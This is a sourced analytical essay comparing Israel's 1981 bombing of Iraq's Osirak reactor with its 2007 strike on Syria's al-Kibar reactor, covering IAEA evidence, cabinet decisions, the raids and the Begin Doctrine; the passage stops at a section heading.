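Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, objected that the case for North Korea's importance seemed to rest on al-Kibar's resemblance to the Yongbyon reactor. It argued that Yongbyon was largely a copy of older designs, so Syria might have done more of the work than the Americans assumed. The design alone is weak evidence, since Britain built reactors of this kind at Calder Hall in the 1950s and engineers have described them widely. But the visits and shipments are hard to explain if Syria was working from published papers. In 2026 a former director of Syria's military research centre told the broadcaster Al Sharq that North Korea had provided the most important expertise and design help, while Syria supplied the site, security and infrastructure.

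American officials thought North Korea helped Syria build the reactor for cash. They considered whether it was a North Korean plant on Syrian soil and concluded that it was Syria's own. Iran's role is much less certain. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman has written that Iranian money paid for the reactor, and an Israeli government adviser said in 2008 that Iran was to receive some of the plutonium. Neither the IAEA nor the American government has established either claim.

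### How many bombs a year

Al-Kibar's likely plutonium output is easier to estimate than Osirak's because al-Kibar would have made plutonium in its own fuel during ordinary operation. Christensen and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 0.88 grams per megawatt-day for Yongbyon. At that rate, al-Kibar would have made about 6.6 kilograms a year if it ran at 25 megawatts for 300 days. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for one bomb about every 15 months. A more sophisticated design that needs only 5 kilograms would allow one every nine months. Output rises in proportion to power, and the IAEA later thought that the reactor might have been able to exceed 25 megawatts.

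An all-out effort at Osirak could have produced a similar amount, but only with French fuel and with French technicians present. Syria could have produced it by running its reactor normally, with no inspectors on site.

### What inspectors found in 2008

The IAEA heard about the reactor only in April 2008, and by then Syria had destroyed most of the evidence. After the raid, workers removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins. On 10 October 2007 they blew up what was left of the building, and by the end of the month they had buried it. Syria later put up a metal-framed building on top.

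The demolition exposed some of what it was meant to hide, because it removed the light outer walls and left the heavy concrete parts visible from above. American analysts could make out the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel, all where the photographs had led them to expect. The IAEA examined satellite images from two governments, which showed the same features. It also bought a radar image, which was consistent with those features as far as its resolution allowed.

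Assad told the BBC that the site was an unfinished military building with nobody in it. As al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) points out, he could easily have allayed suspicion by inviting journalists to see it. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site for one day, 23 June 2008, but kept them out of three other places that foreign governments had linked to the reactor. According to the IAEA, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those places shortly after it first asked to see them.

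The inspectors' samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium must have come from Israel's missiles. It also pointed out that one sample held only three particles and that four others, taken within 30 metres, held none. The IAEA thought the missile explanation improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution, but it could not establish their origin. The other traces were also inconclusive, because the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses.

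The plumbing was better evidence of a reactor. Syria said that the destroyed building was related to missiles and that the river pumps served a civilian water-treatment plant about 5 kilometres away. But before the raid, the pumps supplied the destroyed building and had no pipe to the treatment plant. A return pipe carried water back to the Euphrates downstream. The pumps could supply enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile building would need. After the bombing, Syria connected the pumps to the treatment plant and removed parts of the return pipe.

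Syria's other explanations also conflicted with the evidence. It said that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the pumps running. Syria's atomic energy commission had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the raid.

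In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council the following month. The agency acknowledged that it had lost a great deal of information and that absolute proof was impossible in such cases. It estimated from the images that the core had 843 fuel channels, but it could not say what the three other sites were for.

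### The case against the reactor

A small group of critics remained unconvinced. Robert Kelley, an American engineer and former senior IAEA inspector, was the best qualified of them. In Consortium News' *What Did Israel Bomb in the Syrian Desert in 2007?* (2018), he described a site with no fences, guards or perimeter road, whose water pipes ran under a public highway. He said a nearby pump house for farm water had better security. Guards and fences would have drawn attention to a building that Syria was trying to disguise, so their absence is weaker evidence than Kelley suggested. Still, leaving them out does seem careless for such a valuable project.

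*Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (Kelley, 2015) also says, mistakenly, that American intelligence had only low confidence that the building was a reactor. The officials had high confidence that it was a reactor; their low confidence was about the weapons programme.

Another objection, made in The New Arab's *Did Israel destroy a North Korean reactor in Syria?*, was that the building was not nearly tall enough for a Yongbyon-type reactor, or long enough to hold a cooling pond as well. The IAEA had already addressed this in its 2011 report, which noted that a considerable part of the building was underground, and that known reactors of this type vary in layout and some are partly buried.

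The critics had a stronger case on the uranium particles. Kelley had heard from a member of the 2008 inspection team that the particles came from a changing room and that the soil samples contained none. People could have carried uranium into the changing room from elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), an American research group, had understood that the particles came from soil, but the IAEA's reports refer only to "environmental samples". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, questioned how the inspectors had collected the particles. After talking to a retired inspector who knew the North Korean reactor well, he saw "a high degree of uncertainty" about the whole finding. He and Kelley called for an independent review.

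According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, Syria itself pointed to US claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. That was a good reason to be wary of photographs from anonymous sources, but it did not explain the pipes or the concrete structures, which the IAEA had assessed separately. Nobody had found any fuel for the reactor, which raised a further doubt that had no good answer at the time.

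### What Syria's new government revealed

In 2024, shortly before Assad fell, his government let inspectors take samples at the three related places. In September 2025, the IAEA reported finding chemically processed natural uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the uranium, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*, but they let inspectors return for more samples.

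The missing fuel turned up the next year, when Syria wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a site it had never declared. Grossi went there in August, according to Davenport (2026) in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Of the 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal stored at the site, 55 tonnes were fuel rods. The rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei (2026) in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*. That much scrap is consistent with the IAEA's finding that Syria had made the fuel itself.

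Yongbyon's core held about 50 tonnes of fuel, so 55 tonnes of rods would have been roughly one full load. If Syria had used the fuel as North Korea did, extracting 200 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne, the rods would have contained about 9.7 kilograms of plutonium after about 18 months. That is slightly more than the amount the IAEA assumes one bomb requires, and nearly enough for two bombs of a more sophisticated design.

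Meanwhile, excavators at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called consistent with a reactor, and the agency confirmed its earlier view that the reactor was of the gas-cooled graphite type. News accounts of its confidential report differ slightly on how certain the agency was. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the agency confirmed that the site was a reactor, while *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) uses the older phrase "very likely". The passages that Zappei quotes support the first account, because they list a "nuclear reactor under construction" among the facilities that Assad's government should have declared.

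Syria has also now given the IAEA design information for the reactor, which amounts to an admission. The new government had a motive to cooperate because it wants better relations with the West, but it could hardly have faked 55 tonnes of reactor fuel. Kelley and Jenkins may have been right about the particles from 2008, but the finding that al-Kibar was a reactor no longer depends on those particles.

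### Reprocessing and other gaps

The 2026 report also partly filled the gap in the evidence that had kept American confidence low. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the report's description of the three related sites. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, and another stored construction materials. The third also stored materials, and the IAEA connected it with "planned reprocessing activities". If that is right, Syria intended to separate the plutonium, and it is hard to see why it would have hidden such work if the purpose was peaceful. But the news accounts do not report a finished reprocessing plant or say how far the plans had got.

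An earlier hint of reprocessing came in 2008 and 2009, when inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at a small declared research reactor near Damascus. The Institute for Science and International Security asked whether Syria had been testing reprocessing methods there. Syria eventually said that the particles came from experiments with yellowcake from a phosphate plant at Homs. The IAEA took samples at Homs and in 2011 found nothing that contradicted this explanation.

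It is also unclear where the 73 tonnes of uranium came from. The Homs plant extracted yellowcake from Syrian phosphates, but inspectors who visited in 2004 saw only hundreds of kilograms, about a hundredth of what the fuel would have required. Syria could have produced much more without declaring it, or bought uranium abroad.

Reports about the store conflict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described what is probably the same place, which Israeli officials called "Site 99", a few weeks before the IAEA published its inventory. An American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake and that the IAEA would remove it from the site. The IAEA's inventory lists uranium metal, and Syria says the material will stay in the country under safeguards.

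Inspectors have not finished their work. They found no nuclear material or equipment at two other places they visited on 19 August 2026, but some sample results were still outstanding in September, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026). *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, warned in August that Syria might have other undisclosed sites and stocks. The IAEA repeatedly asked to see the equipment that Assad's workers salvaged from the ruins in 2007, but no public account records where it went.

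## How Israel decided to bomb, and the two raids

Israel tried for six years to stop Osirak by other means before bombing it. It bombed al-Kibar only six months after Olmert first saw the photographs. Both governments treated the reactor's startup as their deadline, because they believed bombing it later would be unsafe.

### Persuasion, sabotage and killings

Israeli diplomats approached France before it had finished negotiating with Iraq. In April 1975 Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, raised the danger of misuse with the French president and prime minister in Paris. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) lists about a dozen such approaches by early 1981. The French answers hardly changed. In July 1977 Israel's ambassador asked France to give Iraq the safer Caramel fuel, and the French foreign minister replied that it was untested and that Iraq had ordered something else. In July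 1980 Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir told the French ambassador that Israel would hold France solely responsible for any misuse. The ambassador answered that an Iraqi nuclear attack on Israel would be lunacy because it would also kill many thousands of Arabs.

Other governments were no more help. Shamir sent a handwritten letter to the Italian foreign minister, and West Germany's chancellor declined to intercede with France. An official of the Shah's government in Iran refused to help raise the alarm because doing so might draw attention to Iran's own nuclear plans. The United States lobbied France and Italy, but in April 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Begin that the effort had failed.

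Israel also used the press. In July 1980 ministers called for a propaganda campaign abroad. That same month the Boston Globe cited observers who thought Israel might bomb the reactor, so Iraq had almost a year's public warning.

On 6 April 1979 bombs exploded in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where reactor parts were awaiting shipment to Iraq. A "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, but the police never caught anyone, and European authorities blamed Mossad. Ford writes that the bombers blew up the cores of both reactors. But Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that they failed to destroy Osirak's core, and that destroying it would have delayed the reactor by years. Ramberg's version fits the timetable better, since France delivered the first fuel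 little more than a year later.

Yehia al-Meshad, a physicist working for Iraq, was murdered in his Paris hotel room on 13 June 1980, having come to oversee that first fuel shipment. Within a month the only witness, a prostitute named Marie-Claude Magal, was also murdered. Newspapers immediately blamed Mossad, but the French authorities were not convinced. Ramberg counts three murdered scientists. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* states as fact that Israel carried out the 1979 sabotage and killed a leading scientist in 1980. Ford cautions that some of the incidents may have had nothing to do with Israel.

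In August 1980 three bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian company making Iraq's laboratories for handling irradiated fuel. Scientists and technicians on the project received threatening letters signed by a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution". Iran had its own reasons for wanting the project to fail, so the signature could have been genuine or a disguise.

None of this stopped the work, and the French fuel arrived within weeks of al-Meshad's death. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian F-4 Phantoms bombed the nuclear centre. Iranian planners could not rule out that the reactor held fuel, so they told the pilots to aim for the laboratories and control building instead. The raid did little damage but gave Iraq another reason to strengthen the site's defences.

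### Begin's cabinet in October 1980

On 14 October 1980 Begin argued for an attack before his security cabinet. Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, were among those who objected. According to Ramberg, the critics doubted that Iraq could build a weapon and that a raid would succeed, and they expected serious political damage inside and outside the Arab world. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* mentions fears of an Arab arms build-up and a European and American embargo. Ford writes that sceptical advisers did not expect Iraq to have enough material for a weapon before 1985.

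Begin answered by invoking the Holocaust, in which his parents and most of his family had died. The writer Rodger Claire says that Begin ended the debate by declaring, "There will be no other Holocaust in this century!", and that nobody dared to oppose him. Rafael Eitan, then the chief of staff, also remembered Begin speaking in these terms.

If an Iraqi bomb meant the destruction of Israel, even a small chance of one might justify a raid, and Saguy's doubts about Iraq's abilities would matter less. But this reasoning held only if bombing would make an Iraqi bomb less likely. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party, challenged that premise in a secret memo to Begin, warning that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst". Peres had arranged the French sale of the Dimona reactor in the 1950s, so he knew how a determined government pursues such a project.

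Ford, drawing on a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, describes a slower decision than the single speech in Claire's scene suggests. On 14 October Begin favoured an attack but still wanted more talks with France and the United States. Soon afterwards, Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin then called an emergency meeting and asked the cabinet to approve the strike in principle, as most of a smaller group of ministers had recommended.

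The ambassador's figure was wrong. France had delivered about 12 kilograms, too little for a bomb by the IAEA's measure, whereas 30 would have been enough. If Ford has the sequence right, the error helped turn Begin's preference into a decision. Fewer people than usual were in a position to question the figure, because Begin had taken over the defence ministry after Ezer Weizman resigned in 1980.

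#### The election of June 1981

Israel attacked three weeks before a general election, and the Labor Party accused Begin of putting on a show for voters. In May he had been behind Peres in the polls, and inflation had exceeded 120 percent the year before. His approval rating rose by five points in the week of the raid, and his Likud party won the election. RealClearHistory's *The Lessons of Operation Opera* (2019) says the raid contributed significantly to the victory. Ford calls domestic politics Begin's main motive for ordering the raid.

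The chronology does not support Ford's conclusion. The air force had been studying a long-range strike since 1977, and ministers approved the attack in October 1980, 13 months before the next election was due. The election better explains why the raid took place in the month it did. Begin believed that Peres would cancel the raid if he won, so he had reason to act before polling day whether or not he also wanted votes.

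Labor's alternative was to wait for President Mitterrand, who was a friend of Peres and had opposed the sale. But on 26 May his foreign minister said France would honour its existing contracts.

Begin's decision to claim the raid publicly is easier to connect with the election campaign. Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s in 1981, later headed INSS, the Israeli research institute that published his paper *The Begin Doctrine*. He writes there that the government had originally decided to say nothing, and he thinks Begin reversed that decision because of the election.

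### Why start-up set the deadline

Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once a reactor is running, fission produces much more dangerous substances in the fuel, such as iodine-131 and caesium-137, and a bomb that broke open the core could scatter them. Osirak was close to Baghdad, and al-Kibar was about 800 metres from the Euphrates. According to *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), Israel's atomic energy commission estimated that bombing the Syrian reactor after start-up would endanger millions of people.

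The radiation danger from a raid would have grown the longer the reactor ran. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so a reactor running at steady power builds up half of its maximum stock of iodine-131 in eight days and almost 90 percent in 24. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and builds up roughly in proportion to running time, so after eight days a reactor would contain less than 3 percent of the caesium it would have after 300. A raid in the first week would therefore have left far less lasting contamination than one a year later, but it could still have released a good deal of iodine.

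The risk of contamination from bombing a reactor after start-up was disputed in both cases. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the ruins of Osirak in 1982, rejected the claim that bombing it after start-up would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike* that Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister in 2007, told colleagues that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates. Most of the other ministers and generals treated start-up as the deadline for an attack.

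This deadline came long before either country could have built a bomb, because each reactor would have needed to run for at least six months to make enough plutonium for one.

The deadline also came before the best evidence could exist, so leaders who accepted it had to act on a forecast. Iraq could not misuse Osirak to make plutonium until the reactor was running, so nobody could have caught it doing so beforehand. In Syria, intelligence agencies had found neither a reprocessing plant nor fuel, and the reactor might have been running by the time they found either. Yadlin describes the dilemma similarly: "at an early stage, attack feasibility is high while legitimacy is low".

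Forecasts of the start-up date were also uncertain. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, says the planners expected Osirak to be fully operational by September 1981. In 2007 the estimates for al-Kibar changed within days, which caused much of the trouble in Olmert's cabinet.

### Olmert's cabinet in 2007

Olmert made up his mind as soon as he saw the evidence from inside the Syrian building. "We knew that whatever happened, that reactor would be destroyed," he said in Ynet's *Olmert*. Wertman writes that until then Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, had doubted that Syria had the knowledge to build a reactor. A small team under Yaakov Amidror, a former head of research in military intelligence, checked the new material and agreed that Israel should destroy the building. Olmert first asked Bush to bomb it, and Bush declined in July.

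The main worry was war with Syria. In the summer of 2006 Israel had fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Syria, for 34 days under rocket fire, and many Israelis considered the war a failure. Syria bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons. In Defense News' *Just declassified how an Israeli operation derailed Syria's nuclear weapons drive* (2018), Yadlin recalls thinking that Syria could fire 100 missiles at Israel the next morning.

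The planners therefore wanted to leave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. He had hidden the reactor from the IAEA and would not want to explain it. Psychologists who had studied him for the Israeli military thought he might let the attack pass if Israel did not boast about it. Officials called this a "zone of denial", and it would work only if the raid was small and quiet. But a small raid was more likely to leave the reactor standing.

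#### Barak's objections

On 14 June the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, reported to the defence minister, Amir Peretz, that the reactor was about to go "hot". Shkedi wanted to attack as soon as possible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former defense minister on Syria reactor strike*. Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, replaced Peretz in mid-June. A few days after Shkedi's report, officials told Barak that Israel had about three months.

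Barak (2022), in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, writes that he found two plans almost ready and rejected both. The first, which he called "Fat Shkedi", was a large air attack that would certainly destroy the reactor. But it would involve fighting Syria's air force and air defences, and Israel could not plausibly deny it. The second was very discreet but might not destroy the reactor. Barak had the air force finish preparing the large attack in case the secret leaked, and asked for a better plan.

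About a week later Shkedi sketched a smaller air raid on a paper napkin, which became "Lean Shkedi". Yadlin proposed a different low-profile operation, which Barak does not describe. It may have been the ground attack by special forces that Makovsky lists among the options. Barak hoped to avoid a war but also prepared for one. He says an American ship delivered 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts to the port of Ashdod one night in August.

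The dispute was sharpest in early August. Olmert, Mossad and most of the generals wanted to attack at once. Barak wanted to wait, but only two ministers, Shaul Mofaz and Avi Dichter, supported him. On 1 August a general began reading out the military's recommendation, and Barak stopped him because officers were supposed to clear such advice with their minister first. Olmert took the general's notes and read them out himself. Olmert feared that the secret would leak while the reactor was starting up, and his generals wanted any war to come before winter. Barak replied that the quiet plans needed a few more weeks and that Israel had the time.

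Olmert suspected that Barak was stalling for his own benefit. The Winograd Commission, the official inquiry into the Lebanon war, was due to publish its final report around the end of the year. If the report forced Olmert out, Barak might order the strike himself and take the credit. According to Wertman, Yadlin shared this suspicion, but Shkedi found it hard to believe of a man with Barak's record. Barak denies it. In the Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of a book on the raid, he accuses Olmert of showing little interest in the details.

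Barak's remarks about bombing a running reactor made his colleagues more suspicious. He writes that he was only trying to calm people by pointing out that even if Israel had discovered the reactor too late, it would have found a way to deal with it. But in Makovsky's version, Barak argued that an early attack on a running reactor would be safe.

Barak was right about the timetable. Syria had still not loaded any fuel when Israel attacked in September, so Shkedi's June warning was premature. The extra weeks gave the air force a plan less likely to start a war. But Barak had also relied on an assurance that intelligence would "absolutely" know if time was running short, which is harder to believe. Even in April 2008, American officials could not say where Syria's uranium was. Unless Israel knew much more than they did, it could have missed the fuel arriving.

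The final evidence was also weaker than it seemed. Wertman writes that by 31 August Israeli commandos had brought back soil with tiny traces of uranium, which officials took as a sign that the reactor would soon start. But all soil contains a little uranium, and even particles from reactor fuel would not have shown when the reactor would start.

On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The cabinet met the next day, and the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, urged an attack that night, before the news got out. He and Yadlin thought an attack was unlikely to start a war. The ministers approved destroying the reactor, with only Dichter abstaining, and left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The three chose the plan called Lean Shkedi, and the aircraft took off within hours.

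### The raid on Osirak

The planners considered sending commandos to Osirak, as Israel had done to free hostages at Entebbe, in Uganda, in 1976. But the reactor was more than 1,000 kilometres away across open desert, and the operation would have needed over 200 people. The planners expected deaths among the commandos, the guards and the foreign scientists. Yadlin recalls that people also had fresh memories of America's failed attempt in April 1980 to rescue its hostages in Iran.

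The air force chose its new F-16s, which could make the journey without refuelling in the air. They carried unguided bombs because clouds could have interfered with the precision weapons available on the older F-4s. The pilots practised for nine months, using a radar dome in the Negev as a stand-in for the reactor.

*Operation Opera*, by Israel's Ministry of Defense, confirms that the air force attacked on Sunday, 7 June 1981, destroyed the Osirak reactor and lost no aircraft. Most other details come from journalists and from participants' later accounts. Eight F-16s and six escorting F-15s left Etzion, a base in the Sinai desert, and crossed Jordan and Saudi Arabia at about 30 metres. They kept radio silence for the hour-and-a-half flight to the target. According to Ford, they flew directly over the yacht of Jordan's King Hussein.

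Near the reactor, the F-16s climbed steeply and dived in pairs. Each aircraft dropped two bombs of about 900 kilograms, and all 16 fell within about 80 seconds. According to Ford, American satellite images later showed that 14 of them had struck within nine metres of the centre of the reactor building.

The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the planners picked a Sunday because they believed the French technicians would be away for the weekend.

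### The raid on al-Kibar

Israel admitted the second raid only in March 2018, and reports of its official statement disagree about which aircraft took part. WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) quotes a reference to four F-16s, while CBS News reported eight F-15s. Defense News gives the most specific account, listing four F-15s from one squadron and two pairs of F-16s from two others. Makovsky had reported the same mix of aircraft in 2012.

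Defense News reports that the aircraft took off at 11.30 p.m. on 5 September, while PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* says 10.30. The earlier time is more likely, because Wertman describes a two-hour flight and the pilots reported success between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m. They were back by about 2.30. Defense News and PBS place the bases in southern Israel, but Makovsky names Ramat David in the north.

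The route and the bomb load are less certain. Makovsky says the aircraft flew up the Mediterranean coast and then east along the border between Syria and Turkey. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* says they flew over Lebanon and Syria and returned through Turkish airspace. Most accounts put the bomb load at 17 tons, but Defense News says nearly 20 and CTech's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* says 24. Makovsky also reports that electronic jamming blinded Syria's air defences and that, according to the Israelis, Syria fired no air-defence missiles.

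The Israeli military judged the al-Kibar reactor beyond repair. Makovsky writes that the raid killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Syria's state news agency said that Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions in an empty area and hurt nobody. Yadlin has written that Israel destroyed both reactors "without casualties", which is true only if he meant Israeli casualties.

### The two decisions compared

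Yadlin recalled that in 1981 he feared the raid might fail, since the pilots had no satellite navigation or aerial refuelling. He worried less about Iraq's response, because Iraq was fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel. In 2007 he was confident about the raid but worried about how Syria would respond.

| | Osirak, 1981 | al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What Israel knew | Iraq had a declared reactor, some weapons-grade fuel and a leader who spoke of an Arab bomb | Syria was hiding a reactor of the North Korean type |
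| What it did not know | Whether Iraq would misuse the reactor | Whether Syria had a reprocessing plant |
| Expected start-up | About September 1981 | Late 2007, after earlier warnings in June |
| Feared result of attacking | Lost pilots, a failed raid, an embargo | War with Syria and Hezbollah |
| Feared result of waiting | Fallout near Baghdad; a Labor government that would cancel the raid | Contamination of the Euphrates; a leak that would let Syria protect the site |
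| Options ruled out | Trusting French and IAEA controls; a commando raid | American-led diplomacy; a large air attack |

Both governments also ruled out letting the neighbour build a bomb and relying on Israel's own presumed nuclear weapons to deter its use. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Ford quotes, says that Israel's leaders doubted that the nuclear balance that restrained the superpowers could work in the Middle East, because they thought Israel was too vulnerable and did not trust Arab governments, Saddam's least of all. Saguy and Peres questioned how close Iraq was to a bomb and whether a raid would help, and Barak questioned only the plan and the date. None of them argued that Israel could live with a nuclear-armed Iraq or Syria.

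## The Begin Doctrine and the claim of self-defence

On 8 June 1981, the day after the Osirak raid, Begin's government published a statement that defended the attack and announced a general policy. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, sent the official English text to the Security Council in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Government of Israel, 1981).

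The Israeli government claimed that Iraq had designed the Osirak reactor to make Hiroshima-size bombs for use against Israel, and that Israel had to destroy it before it started up in July or September 1981.

The policy is in the last two sentences. Israel would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people", and it would defend its citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal". Many later accounts quote a different translation, printed in newspapers, which begins "On no account shall we permit".

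### What the doctrine covers

The statement does not define "enemy". Shahin Berenji, in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), interprets the doctrine as applying to states that seek Israel's elimination. Iraq in 1981 fits that description, but Israel alone decides which other states do.

"Weapons of mass destruction" normally includes chemical and biological weapons, but Israel has applied the doctrine mainly to nuclear programmes. Syria already had chemical weapons in 2007, and Israel bombed only the reactor.

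The word "develop" sets a low threshold, since an enemy does not need to have a weapon, let alone be preparing to use it. The government itself wrote that the danger from Osirak had arisen "progressively". That is a fair description of a weapons programme, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim of self-defence, which normally requires an emergency.

On 15 June, Begin told an American television interviewer that the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel", an idea that was not in the statement. This was a prediction, since no prime minister can commit his successors in this way, and in 2007 Olmert's ministers argued for months before they voted. Begin made it two weeks before an election that he thought might bring in a prime minister who disagreed with him.

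Some of the statement's claims were wrong. The government said no foreign experts had been hurt, but the raid had killed a Frenchman. It also claimed that after Iran raided the site in September 1980, Saddam had said Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone. Time's *Attack* describes Begin reading the passage aloud from a Baghdad newspaper at a press conference on 9 June. A British government letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive concludes that Saddam does not appear to have said this. The Iraqi text had attributed to "Begin and the Zionist circles" the view that the reactor endangered Israel. Saddam's 1975 remark about an Arab atomic weapon was better evidence for Israel, and Blum cited a version of it to the Security Council four days after the government's statement.

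### Where Israel has applied it

Israel had acted on this principle long before Begin announced it. In 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German scientists had helped build. Mossad responded with Operation Damocles, a campaign of letter bombs and threats against the scientists.

| Country | Programme | What Israel did |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1960s | Rockets built with German help | Attacked and threatened the scientists |
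| Iraq, 1981 | One large reactor, not yet running | Bombed it after years of diplomacy and suspected sabotage |
| Pakistan | Enrichment and reprocessing; first tests in 1998 | No known attack |
| Libya | Uranium purchases and a secret enrichment programme, given up in 2003 | No known attack |
| Syria, 2007 | One hidden reactor, not yet running | Bombed it |
| Iran | Dispersed and partly buried enrichment plants | Sabotage and killings for years, then air campaigns in 2025 and 2026 |

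In the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Israel's representative, Blum, warns that Pakistan was pursuing both enrichment and reprocessing with equipment outside safeguards. He also mentions Libya, which had bought several hundred tons of uranium from Niger.

Pakistan had never recognised Israel, but its main enemy was India, and unlike Iraq it had not fought in the Arab–Israeli wars. Its enrichment plant at Kahuta was about 3,500 kilometres from Israel, more than three times as far as Osirak. In the 1980s the United States depended on Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance fighting the Soviet Union, so a raid would have damaged an important partner of Israel's main ally. After 1998 Pakistan could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

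Libya was openly hostile to Israel and much closer, so hostility cannot explain every case. Its nuclear programme progressed slowly, and Israel never faced a Libyan reactor that was about to start.

Iran is the most informative case. Its government had been hostile since 1979, and its enrichment plant at Natanz became public knowledge in 2002, but Israel waited until June 2025 to bomb it. By then the target had become harder to destroy. Berenji points out that Israel had spent almost two years weakening Hezbollah and Iran's other allies, and that few Iranian missiles and drones had got through Israel's defences. An attack had become less risky for Israel, which probably influenced the timing more than any change in Iran's attitude.

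Blum told the UN Security Council on 12 June 1981 that Israel had spared two smaller reactors in Iraq because both were running and bombing them could have released radiation.

"Under no circumstances" therefore overstates the policy. Israel has bombed a country's nuclear programme when it considered that country a mortal enemy, could reach the target and thought it could bear the consequences. The same could be said of most decisions to use force, and three countries are too few to show which condition matters most. Governments of different parties have acted on the doctrine, so it is more than rhetoric, but an enemy could not reliably predict an attack from its text.

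### The argument over Israel's own weapons

Olara Otunnu, Uganda's ambassador, noticed that Blum had spoken at length about Osirak without mentioning Dimona. In the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), he compared Israel's call for a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East to an armed bandit's lecture on obeying the law, delivered to a courtroom he has taken hostage.

Spain's ambassador, Jaime de Piniés, warned that if other countries followed Israel's example and tried to destroy the nuclear capacity Israel was said to have, the result would be a conflict of incalculable size. By Begin's standard, an Arab government that regarded Israel as a mortal enemy could have claimed the right to bomb Dimona. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of the doctrine has to justify treating Israel differently from Iraq on grounds that would apply to any country.

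Israel's main answer was that Iraq wanted to destroy it, while Israel had no such aim. Blum quoted a former Iraqi president who called for the "liquidation" of Israel, and an ambassador who said in 1978 that the only solution was war. Iraq's National Charter of February 1980 renounced force between states but excluded Israel, on the grounds that it was a "deformed entity" and not a state.

These statements are good evidence of hostility but weaker evidence that Iraq would have used a bomb, since doing so would have invited retaliation and killed many Arabs. Begin's government thought even a small risk was too great for a country of Israel's size. According to Time, an attacker could have destroyed all of Israel's airbases in a single strike, leaving Israel unable to hit back, and the country could not afford to keep armed aircraft permanently in the air.

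Israel's nuclear opacity made this argument difficult to test. Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike might have deterred Iraq, but Israel could not discuss this without admitting that it had them. The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman had proposed open deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* that spring, and Ghassan Tuéni, Lebanon's ambassador, read it aloud to the Council as proof of Israeli arrogance. Feldman's proposal was also an alternative to the Begin Doctrine, because a state that trusted its deterrent would have had less need to bomb its neighbours' reactors.

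#### Safeguards and the treaty

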